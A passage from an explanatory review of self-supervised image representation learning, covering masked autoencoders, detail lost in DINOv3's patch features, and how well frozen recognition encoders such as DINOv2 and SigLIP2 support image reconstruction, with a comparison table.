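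In an original masked autoencoder with 32 blocks, the best features for general use also appeared before the final layer, as early as the 20th block. Yang and colleagues, like He and colleagues, think the encoder's last blocks specialise in reconstruction, and suspect that the original decoder was too weak to handle reconstruction alone. Increasing the decoder from 8 blocks to 32 raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 35.3% to 55.8%. A still larger decoder did worse, possibly because it left the encoder with too little to learn.

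Joint-embedding methods can lose detail as they get better at recognition. When Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 7 billion weights in *DINOv3*, classification accuracy kept rising, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 updates and eventually fell below its early level. Each patch's code had become more like the code for the whole image, so it held less information about its own location. The researchers added a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network. This repaired the segmentation results with only a mild effect on most classification tests.

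### Reconstructing from recognition features

If reconstruction and recognition were incompatible aims, a decoder could not rebuild an image from the features of an encoder trained for recognition. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this by freezing several pretrained encoders and training only a decoder for each. It compares the results with those of SD-VAE, the autoencoder used by many image generators. The table measures reconstruction by how far the statistics of the rebuilt images differ from those of the originals.

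| Encoder | How the encoder was trained | Reconstruction (lower is better) | Linear probe on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | reconstructing images | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | predicting hidden patches | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2 | matching images with text | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2 | making codes agree | 0.49 | 84.5% |

Comparing SD-VAE with the other models is an unfair test of training methods because SD-VAE compresses a 256×256 image to 4,096 numbers, while the others use 196,608, as many as the image itself. The masked autoencoder and DINOv2 make a better comparison, since their codes are the same size. The masked autoencoder reconstructed images much better than DINOv2, but its linear-probe accuracy was 16.5 points lower.

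*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved reconstruction from a frozen DINOv3 encoder by using the sum of its last 23 layers as the code, instead of the final layer alone. The earlier layers hold more fine detail, and the squared reconstruction error fell to roughly a sixth of its previous value. Linear-probe accuracy barely changed, at 85.2% against 85.4%. The sum of 23 layers reconstructed best, but an image generator trained on it scored 1.25 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 1.06 for one trained on the sum of 7 layers.
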